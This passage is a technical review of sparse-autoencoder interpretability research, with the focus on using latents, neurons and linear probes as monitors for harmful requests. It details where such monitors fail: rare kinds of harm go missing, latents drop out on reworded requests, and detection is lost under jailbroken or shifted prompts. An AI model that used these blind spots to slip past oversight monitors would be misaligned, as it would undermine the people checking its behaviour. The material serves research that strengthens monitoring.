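Chanin and colleagues also use k-sparse probes to measure splitting. They fit a probe on one latent, then two, and so on up to 15, and count a split whenever the additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. In the SAE with separate latents for capital and lowercase L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For the letter N, extra latents made almost no difference. Splits were more frequent at lower L0.

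The 0.03 threshold also determines which misses can count as absorption. Suppose a concept's main latent never fires wrongly and catches 80% of cases. A second latent that catches another 10% raises F1 from 0.89 to 0.95, so it counts as part of a split. One that catches another 3% raises F1 by less than 0.02, so it doesn't, and the cases it catches are treated as possible absorption. A developer who adds latents to a monitor until the score stops improving will likewise leave out the latents for rare kinds of harm.

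Other researchers have found concepts divided in ways one would not predict from a list of labels. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance with about four of its 2,304 latents active per column, which suggests that many of the original latents are partly combinations of shared pieces. Chanin and colleagues mention a latent for Einstein that split into pieces such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

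Autoencoders can also divide a concept that varies along a scale among many latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents for Llama 3.1 8B cover only part of such a scale. With calendar years, most of the dictionaries they tested had some latents that responded to a decade and others to the final digit. If a model represented the severity of a request on a similar scale, a developer might find no single latent that tracked severity.

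### Sensitivity without labels

Sensitivity, the measure that Tian and colleagues introduced, needs no labelled concept, so researchers can apply it to thousands of latents. For each latent, Tian and colleagues search 2 million tokens of text and keep 15 short examples: the 10 on which it fires most strongly and 5 more sampled with a preference for stronger firing. Each example includes ten tokens on either side of the one where the latent fires. They exclude latents that stop firing when the text is cut this short. A language model then writes ten new texts, and they test the latent on these.

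Ten texts give a noisy estimate of a latent's sensitivity. If all 1,347 well-labelled latents had a sensitivity of 0.8, chance alone would put about 44 of them at 0.5 or below, but almost certainly none at 0.2 or below. Some of the 82 that scored 0.5 or less may therefore be more sensitive than their scores suggest. The 23 that scored 0.2 or less are too many to attribute to chance, though in some cases the language model may have misunderstood what the examples had in common.

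Sensitivity can also overstate how well a latent detects a concept, because the new texts imitate texts on which the latent fired. If a latent for harmful requests fires on weapons and fraud but never on nerve agents, the language model will be given examples about weapons and fraud and will probably write more of the same. The latent could score 1.0 without being tested on a single request about nerve agents. Low sensitivity is still a good reason to reject a latent, but a latent with high sensitivity may miss kinds of harm that are absent from its examples.

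### Paraphrases and the TopK budget

A monitor should also give the same answer when a user rewords a request. Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) for TopK SAEs, where only the k highest-scoring latents can fire. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged, and measured how often a latent that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase.

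The main experiments use layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Latents count as rare if they fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations and common if they fire on at least half. Moving from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 latents with k = 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of common latents fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

Since both the width and k had changed, the researchers then trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. Averaged over widths, the results for k were:

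| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a developer who chose k by reconstruction error would get less stable latents.

Latents drop out more often when more of them are allowed to fire. Huang and colleagues attribute this to crowding: scores far down the ranking lie close together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In one of their examples, rewording "transcends language" as "surpasses language barriers" moved a latent from rank 128, the last place in the budget, to rank 155. When they grouped active latents by how far their scores lay above the cutoff, 94% of those in the closest group dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest.

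The distance to the cutoff clearly predicts which latents drop out, but the evidence that competition causes the loss is weaker. These SAEs set negative scores to zero after the ranking, and at large k the cutoff is often negative. When it is, competitors can't displace a firing latent, which stops firing only if its own score drops to zero or below. The averages may also exaggerate the harm. If the encoder stayed the same, a larger k could only add latents to the active set, so part of the fall may come from weak firings that a smaller k would have excluded and a monitor with a sensible threshold would ignore. But the researchers trained a new SAE for each k, so the encoder changed as well, and the averages can't separate the two effects.

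The study's design limits how far its results apply to monitors. The researchers averaged the activations over each text before encoding them, whereas a monitor usually reads one token at a time. They trained on only 10 million tokens, very few by the field's standards. They also left out latents that fire on less than 0.5% of activations, about three quarters of those that fire at all, and a latent for a rare kind of harm would probably be among them. The loss was as large for latents of intermediate frequency, which fell from 0.683 to 0.617, as for rare ones.

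The proposed repair, pairwise rank stabilization, trains the SAE on pairs of a text and its paraphrase. For each latent that fires on the original, training adds an extra loss unless the latent's score on the paraphrase exceeds the scores just below the cutoff by a small margin. On texts not used to design the repair, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5 1.5B (0.929 to 0.946), and on Gemma 2 9B sensitivity fell slightly (0.647 to 0.639).

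In a further check, the share of latents that kept firing on the right paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between this share and the share for a mismatched paraphrase hardly changed, from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the improvement therefore came from latents firing more readily on any text, which would give a monitor more false alarms. Huang and colleagues measured how stable latents are, not whether they detect harm, and they leave open whether the latents that drop out match concepts a person would recognise.

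### Four changes to training

Other researchers have tried to remove the incentive for absorption. For example, in the two-concept case with 100 tokens, 20 contain only the general concept w₁, 5 contain both w₁ and w₂, and 75 contain neither. The ordinary L1 penalty favours the absorbing dictionary, while each of the three other quantities below favours the faithful one.

| Quantity over 100 tokens | Faithful | Absorbing |
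|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 30 | 27.1 |
| Matryoshka: squared error using latent 1 alone | 5 | 10 |
| Tree SAE: squared error when latent 2 needs latent 1 | 0 | 10 |
| C²R: weighted penalty on the pair | 0 | 3.8 |

Bussmann and colleagues introduced **Matryoshka SAEs**. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes their training loss, which adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, such as the first 2,000 latents, the first 10,000 and then all of them. The early latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a general latent that fails to activate on a special case increases the error.

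On SAEBench, a public suite of eight tests for SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B showed much less absorption and splitting than other designs. They were also among the best at classifying text from a few latents. This classification test is the closest of these to monitoring, but it doesn't use harmful requests. The next section covers doubts about such benchmarks.

The extra reconstructions increase the compute needed for training. Jin and colleagues say that the design sacrifices reconstruction quality, while Martin-Linares and Ling call its reconstruction competitive. Hedging is also a risk, because the smallest nested dictionary is narrow. The Matryoshka error in the table would be even lower if latent 1 tilted towards w₂, as in the earlier one-latent case.

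**Tree SAEs**, by Cao and colleagues, make the hierarchy explicit by assigning each specific latent to a general one and letting it fire only when the general latent does. Absorption then ruins the reconstruction, because a general latent that fails to fire also keeps its specific latents from firing. A loss on each level of the tree pushes the general latent to contribute to the specific concept. During training, the method periodically reassigns specific latents that have stopped firing to other general latents.

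Cao and colleagues report that a four-level Tree SAE with an L0 of 80 did as well as or better than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption and preserving the model's predictions. They evaluated the quality of the dictionary but didn't test a safety monitor. The rule is a drawback for a monitor because when the general latent misses a request, none of the latents below it can fire either. Any activation above zero also satisfies the rule, so a general latent could satisfy it while staying below the monitor's threshold. In one Tree SAE, a latent for expressions of time fired weakly whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" did, and weak firings like these could cause false alarms.

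**Cross-sample consistency regularisation** (C²R) compares latents across a batch of tokens. Jin and colleagues pair each latent with the one whose decoder column is most similar to its own. They take the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over the batch, add the two roots, and multiply the result by the squared similarity of the columns. In the example, the sums before weighting are 7.24 for the faithful dictionary and 7.63 for the absorbing one. The weight is 0 for the faithful dictionary, because its columns are at right angles, and 0.5 for the absorbing one.

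The theoretical guarantee is partial because the sum, before weighting, is lowest when latent 2 has absorbed one third of w₁ and rises only beyond that point. In a trained SAE with 65,536 latents, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs were in the range where the guarantee applies. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. These improvements in the dictionary don't establish that a monitor built on it would catch more harmful requests.

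**Attribution-guided distillation** is meant to find latents worth keeping across training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling train a Matryoshka SAE, estimate how much each of its most general latents affects the model's next-token predictions, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. They copy those latents' encoder rows into a new SAE, freeze them and train everything else again. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. A frozen row can't develop new gaps by learning to subtract a more specific concept, but it keeps any gaps it already had.

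SAEs trained around these 197 latents improved on several SAEBench measures, but finding the latents took seven training runs. Again, the evidence comes from benchmarks rather than a test of a safety monitor. The selection rule also disfavours latents for rare harms. It scores each latent by the 99th percentile of its effect over a sample of tokens, so a latent that is inactive on more than 99% of them scores zero and can't be selected. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that didn't reappear in new training runs mostly responded to rare surface forms. Distillation therefore helps least with the latents that tend not to reappear.

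## Tests against known answers, random dictionaries and single neurons

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so Cao, Jin and the other researchers who changed how SAEs are trained had to judge their dictionaries by benchmark scores. Labelling inputs, for example by sorting tokens by first letter, establishes which ones have a property, but not whether the model stores that property as one direction, as several, or as something other than a direction. A complete list may not even exist. According to an Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the idea that a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe a model follows from the strong assumptions that the model represents everything linearly and that each feature has its own representation.

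Researchers can generate artificial activations from concepts they choose, which gives them a correct dictionary to compare with the SAE's. They can also fix part of an SAE at random values and see how far its scores fall. If the scores hardly fall, a high score is weak evidence that training found the model's concepts.

### Recovering concepts that the researchers chose

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the synthetic test, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, with strengths near 1. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Both settings matched the data, which no developer can arrange for a real model. They scored each of the original directions by its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder column. A score of 1 means the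 two point the same way, and a score above 0.8 indicates a match.

The test covered TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of activations instead of for each one. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 out of 3,200.

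The more realistic version gave the concepts frequencies ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The frequencies help explain how a dictionary can score 71% while lacking most of the concepts. The most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all activity, so recovering those captures much of it, and mixtures of the other concepts can supply some of the remainder. If the recovered 8% are the most common concepts, the rarest of them appears on about one activation in 35. On the same assumption, the rarest of the 43% that TopK recovered appears on about one in 1,100, and few developers would want a safety monitor for anything that common.

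Real SAEs evidently do better than one in 35, since the Arabic-script latent described earlier responds to a concept found on 0.13% of tokens. The synthetic test is probably harder than the real task because it packs so many concepts into 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1. With 20 concepts active, these overlaps add noise of nearly 0.5 to a reading that should be about 1 for an active concept and 0 for an inactive one, so dozens of inactive concepts look as strong as an active one. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. If about 107 concepts are active at once, as the L0 of the SAE mentioned earlier suggests, the same calculation gives noise of about 0.2, and hardly any inactive concept would be mistaken for an active one.

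Korznikov and colleagues note that the concepts in their test occur independently, and they expect a more realistic test to be harder. Correlations between concepts would plausibly make it harder, because they cause hedging, but the extra dimensions would make it easier. The 7–9% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of concepts a Gemma SAE has found. The test does show that an SAE with the right size and L0 can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss nearly all the rare concepts.

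### Dictionaries with random parts

For the random controls, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, together with three crippled versions of each:

- In the **frozen decoder**, the columns keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
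- In the **frozen encoder**, the rows keep their random starting values, so the SAE can learn only its thresholds and its decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
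| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The accuracy columns come from k-sparse probes that classify texts by categories such as profession, language and news topic. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score comes from the RAVEL test. In one example, the researchers copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

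Korznikov and colleagues also scored automatic labels for 200 latents from each dictionary. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, whose latents read random directions, about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7. One latent from an SAE with restricted training was labeled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". They also cite evidence that SAEs find interpretable latents in transformers whose weights are still random.

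Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. With tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. If a developer searches the labels for "requests for help with violence" and finds a good match, the latent may still be useful, but the match doesn't show that the model has a unit for such requests. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

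The paper's claim that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, however. It relies on picking the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The frozen decoder came closest on classification but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen one did the reverse. For a monitor, the most relevant control is the frozen encoder, because the encoder alone decides when a latent fires. With five latents, a probe on the frozen encoder was wrong 27% of the time, compared with 15% for the trained SAE. At layer 19, the error rates were 19% and 10%. Training clearly helped, but it helped least when the monitor used only one latent.

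The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because training can still turn every column a long way towards a concept. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the start, whereas random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a column has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to an arbitrary concept, but a latent doesn't need to be that close to be useful. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a chosen direction, accuracy with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

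TopK was the one design that did well on synthetic data. On Gemma, crippled TopK SAEs stayed competitive with trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simple setting. But if the scores can't show that an SAE has found the right concepts, they also can't show that it has missed them.

### Which benchmark scores hold up

Some of the narrow gaps in these comparisons may come from the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, first author of the absorption paper, audited six tests from SAEBench, the suite used to support many of the claims for newer designs. He left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one particular fault.

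Two of the six tests switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are set to zero. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to the probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether the probes for other classes still work.

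Chanin first ran every test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise in the test. He used that spread to calculate how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each run once, must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
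| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Standard sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Standard sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents switched off | 0.351 | 0.086 |

Korznikov and colleagues used standard sparse probing. With one latent, the gap between their trained SAE and the frozen decoder was about 0.03, below the 0.035 that Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between two single runs. With five latents, the gap was about 0.05, four times the smallest reliable difference for that test. The two dictionaries therefore appear tied partly because the one-latent test is too noisy to separate them. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise, but the one-latent gap still wasn't statistically significant.

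A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tracked SAEs' scores during training. When he switched off 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. He then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known concepts, many arranged in hierarchies, and compared the test scores with how well each SAE had recovered the concepts. When he switched off many latents, SAEs that recovered the concepts better tended to get lower SCR scores. He recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

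The other tests could distinguish very different SAEs but were less reliable at distinguishing similar ones. Chanin trained each of four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from noise with any confidence, and four of them measured reconstruction. The other three were the combined RAVEL score and the scores on a test called sae-probes with one latent and with five. On standard sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

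Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. Like standard sparse probing, it fits a classifier to a few latents, but it uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the classifier more carefully. Its reliability is useful for judging monitors, because a k-sparse monitor also fits a classifier to a few latents. RAVEL and automatic labelling are also fairly repeatable, but Chanin couldn't check them against known concepts, because RAVEL needs a real language model and automatic labelling needs real text. Small SAEBench gains for a new training method, including some described in the previous section, are hard to trust unless the researchers repeated both the training and the tests.

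### Training the same autoencoder twice

The three Matryoshka runs disagreed because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values learn different dictionaries, an effect Paulo and Belrose had already documented. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (November 2026), Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues proposed a way to measure the disagreement and find which latents cause it.

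What counts as the same latent depends on what one compares. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can write in exactly the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together and write at right angles, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. A monitor depends on when a latent fires, so the relevant measure for latent j of one SAE and latent k of the other is

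ρ(j, k) = E[f_j g_k] / √(E[f_j²] E[g_k²])

where f and g are the latent values of the two SAEs and E is the average over tokens. It is 1 if the two always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire together.

The method then matches whole dictionaries. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation in its dictionary, and the method assigns the weight of one dictionary to the other in a way that keeps the total mismatch low. The mismatch between two latents is 2(1 − ρ). A latent can divide its weight among several partners, so the method can represent absorption. In the earlier example, the general concept appears on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%. If the first SAE is faithful and the second absorbs, the best match sends 80% of the first SAE's general latent's weight to the second SAE's general latent and 20% to the absorbing latent. A developer could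 see this split without any labels. In a full dictionary, though, thousands of latents compete for the same weight, and Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the fractions no longer have such a simple meaning.

They first tried the method on five SAEs for a very small language model. Each SAE had 64 latents and was trained on the same stories in the same order. The average mismatch was between 1.03 and 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2, which corresponds to a ρ of slightly under 0.5. The calculation smooths the matching, which raises the mismatch, so the true agreement is somewhat better.

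Latents that differ can get the same label. In one pair, both latents had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens, and a person would probably describe them the same way. Nearly 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight, so the second had about 1.8 times the weight of the first.

Latents that fire rarely or weakly differ most between runs. For three larger models, including GPT-2 small, Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the latents by weight. The strongest latents, which carry half of the total weight, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch between runs, while the weakest, which carry only a tenth of the weight, accounted for 28–40%. A latent for a rare harm would normally be in the weak group because it seldom fires.

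This matters whenever a developer has to retrain the dictionary, for example after an update to the language model. Latent 4,071 in the new dictionary is unrelated to latent 4,071 in the old one, so the developer has to find a suitable latent again, check its label and set a new threshold. The developer also has to measure recall again, because the new latent might miss different requests. It might miss some kind of fraud where the old one missed nerve agents, even though both are labelled "harmful requests". The matching method can suggest successors for the old latent, but to find new gaps, the developer has to test every new dictionary on a fixed set of labelled harmful requests that includes the rare kinds.

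A linear probe also needs refitting after a model update. But a difference-in-means probe has no random starting point, so the same examples and model always give the same probe.

### Single neurons

A monitor that read the model's own neurons would need no dictionary, but researchers had rejected neurons because most seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, challenges that view. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at the AI company Goodfire and earlier launched OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

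Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image model, that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which both images contain. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", to "diy", and also to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

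For language models, his main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts "poles", meaning a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% remain unexplained. He also went back to GPT-2 XL, where the 2023 project interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The rise from 1.7% to 70% partly reflects a looser standard, because having one main meaning is easier to satisfy than having an explanation that predicts when the neuron fires.

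Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. He also objects that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

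Two other papers give the claim some support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Tigges and Cammarata both work at Goodfire, so the second paper isn't independent confirmation.

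Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This helps someone tracing how a model reaches an answer, but a monitor's reliability also depends on whether a neuron is tied to different concepts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is clear, but a monitor that used it to detect hacking tools would also flag prompts about the Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention "John".

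If Cammarata is right, developers could avoid several of the faults above by using neurons instead of SAE features. Neurons have no reconstruction error, they don't change when someone trains another dictionary, and no sparsity penalty pushes a general neuron to stay inactive where a specific one fires. Developers would also have much less reason to train an SAE just to get readable units.

He could be right about neurons and still be wrong that superposition is absent everywhere. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a neuron could have several meanings without superposition. Superposition can also occur without such neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so their directions would have to overlap there even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. A monitor on the residual stream would still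 have to separate them.

Neurons could also miss harmful requests for reasons unrelated to mixed meanings. If each neuron responds to one narrow concept, a concept as broad as harmful intent is likely to be split among many neurons, just as it can be among latents. Small offshoots also matter when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million conversations, an offshoot that appeared in one in 1,000 harmless conversations would produce about ten false alarms for every harmful conversation.

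## Detecting harmful requests: comparisons with linear probes

Distortions in a dictionary's concepts and its benchmark scores may not show how useful it is as a monitor. A more direct test is to train a latent-based detector and a linear probe on the same labelled requests, then compare them on requests left out of training. Smith and colleagues published such a comparison in March 2025, and the results helped persuade their team at Google DeepMind to move away from SAE research.

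### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues took activations from the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a version of Gemma 2 trained to hold conversations. They labelled each prompt by what the user was asking for, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreak wording to harmful prompts and placed dangerous-looking text inside harmless tasks that didn't require the model to act on it. A detector that only looked for alarming words would wrongly flag the harmless tasks.

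The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 from the same sources. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, including AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Its jailbreak wordings and harmless tasks did not appear in the training set.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. The researchers then tried k-sparse probes with 2 to 50 latents. Five or more latents closed most of the gap. With about 20, the probe was nearly perfect on familiar data but still clearly worse than the linear probe on the shifted set. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

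Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite result, but this one agrees with the prediction derived earlier from absorption. It doesn't establish that absorption was the cause, because the researchers changed the sources and wording of the prompts and did not leave out one kind of harm.

The original SAEs, from the Gemma Scope collection, may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without any replies written by the model. The researchers therefore used conversations to train new SAEs and to fine-tune the original ones. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so a lack of such requests in the SAE's training data probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. However, the fine-tuning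 was short, and new latents may not have had time to form.

The linear probe scored so high that the test couldn't show how either method would do on a harder shift. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 could still raise about 1,000 false alarms before it caught a harmful one.

### Competing explanations

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would give each of these its own latent or small group of latents. They suggest four ways this could be wrong:

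- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The labels might also depend on the labellers' values, but then it is surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.
- The SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form.
- The dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter, so that the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
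- The SAE may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signal, so a short list of latents is no more likely to contain the real signal.

The researchers suspect a mixture of these. Better SAEs could fix the second and third, while the first would limit any SAE. The fourth suggests that a developer should remove latents for accidental patterns. The researchers had already partly addressed this by using latents to find and correct formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca. That also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same differences.

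Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, removed suspect latents from detectors for malicious prompts. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, he treated as suspect those whose weight fell by more than half when he left one dataset out of the training data. Removing the 14 suspect latents for Llama 3.1 8B lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, because other latents made up for them. Removing the 22 for Gemma 3 27B raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. These results are evidence against the fourth explanation as the main one, although a person reading the labels might have removed different latents.

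Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening but said it would not have made them change direction by itself. Other groups had also reported negative results when using SAEs to probe models, remove knowledge from them and change their behaviour. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, at least in the short term, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Google DeepMind released another collection, Gemma Scope 2, the same year. The team also concluded that developers could already use linear probes as monitors for unsafe behaviour in advanced models, and that these probes need little computation.

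Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has built methods on SAEs, argued instead that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the arguments for expecting this were weak to begin with. In his view, a k-sparse probe might generalise no better than an ordinary probe even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. He would consider the test fairer if a person used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier could use.

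A co-author of the study replied that if SAEs are meant to be useful, they should help with tasks people care about. He also took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The linear probe performed better whoever is right, so a developer choosing a monitor has little reason to care about the disagreement. But if Marks is right, improving the SAE wouldn't necessarily improve the k-sparse probe.

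### What the reconstruction loses

To test whether the SAE had lost relevant information, Smith and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h. This probe can draw on every active latent, so the limit on k can't explain a lower score. The table shows the drop in AUROC from a probe on h.

| SAE | Training set | Validation set | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
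| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the shifted set, the original SAE lowered the AUROC from about 0.999 to about 0.951. The chance that a random harmful prompt scored below a random harmless one therefore rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of this loss.

The small losses on familiar data show that the reconstruction kept nearly everything needed there. On the shifted set, the SAE may have discarded information needed for the new prompts, or the information may have survived but the probe's direction happened to work only for the familiar prompts. Fitting a new probe to reconstructions of the shifted prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

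The training loss explains how an SAE can discard a faint signal. Suppose a concept has strength s along a direction at right angles to everything else, and one latent, with a decoder column of length 1, is available to represent it. If the latent has value f, the concept contributes

(s − f)² + λf

to a loss with an L1 penalty. This is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at f = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 gives the latent a value of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. A concept of strength 0.15 doesn't activate the latent at all, so the whole concept stays in the reconstruction error. The loss takes no account of whether that faint concept separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A linear probe on h can give it a large weight, provided the labelled examples reveal it.

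In Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, each active latent adds λ to the loss whatever its value, so representing the concept lowers the loss only if s² is greater than λ. The SAE still omits weak concepts, but it can reconstruct strong ones in full.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had seen signs of this in 2024, when they built detectors for prompts related to biological weapons. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* reports that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on latents or on the full activations. Where latents did worse than the full activations, adding the reconstruction error closed the gap. However, the researchers suspected that the error contained remnants of concepts that the latents had already captured, like the 0.2 in the example above, so a signal in the error isn't necessarily missing from the latents.

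*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) makes a more direct comparison on another task, detecting whether a document was used to fine-tune a model. Detectors performed worse when they used only the SAE's reconstruction, and detectors that used the reconstruction error recovered much of the lost signal. Detection worked better from the error than from the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model families. Text length, word counts and activation size did not explain the pattern. Fine-tuning on a document probably leaves a fainter signal than harmful intent does, so the reconstruction may lose less of the signal for harmful requests.

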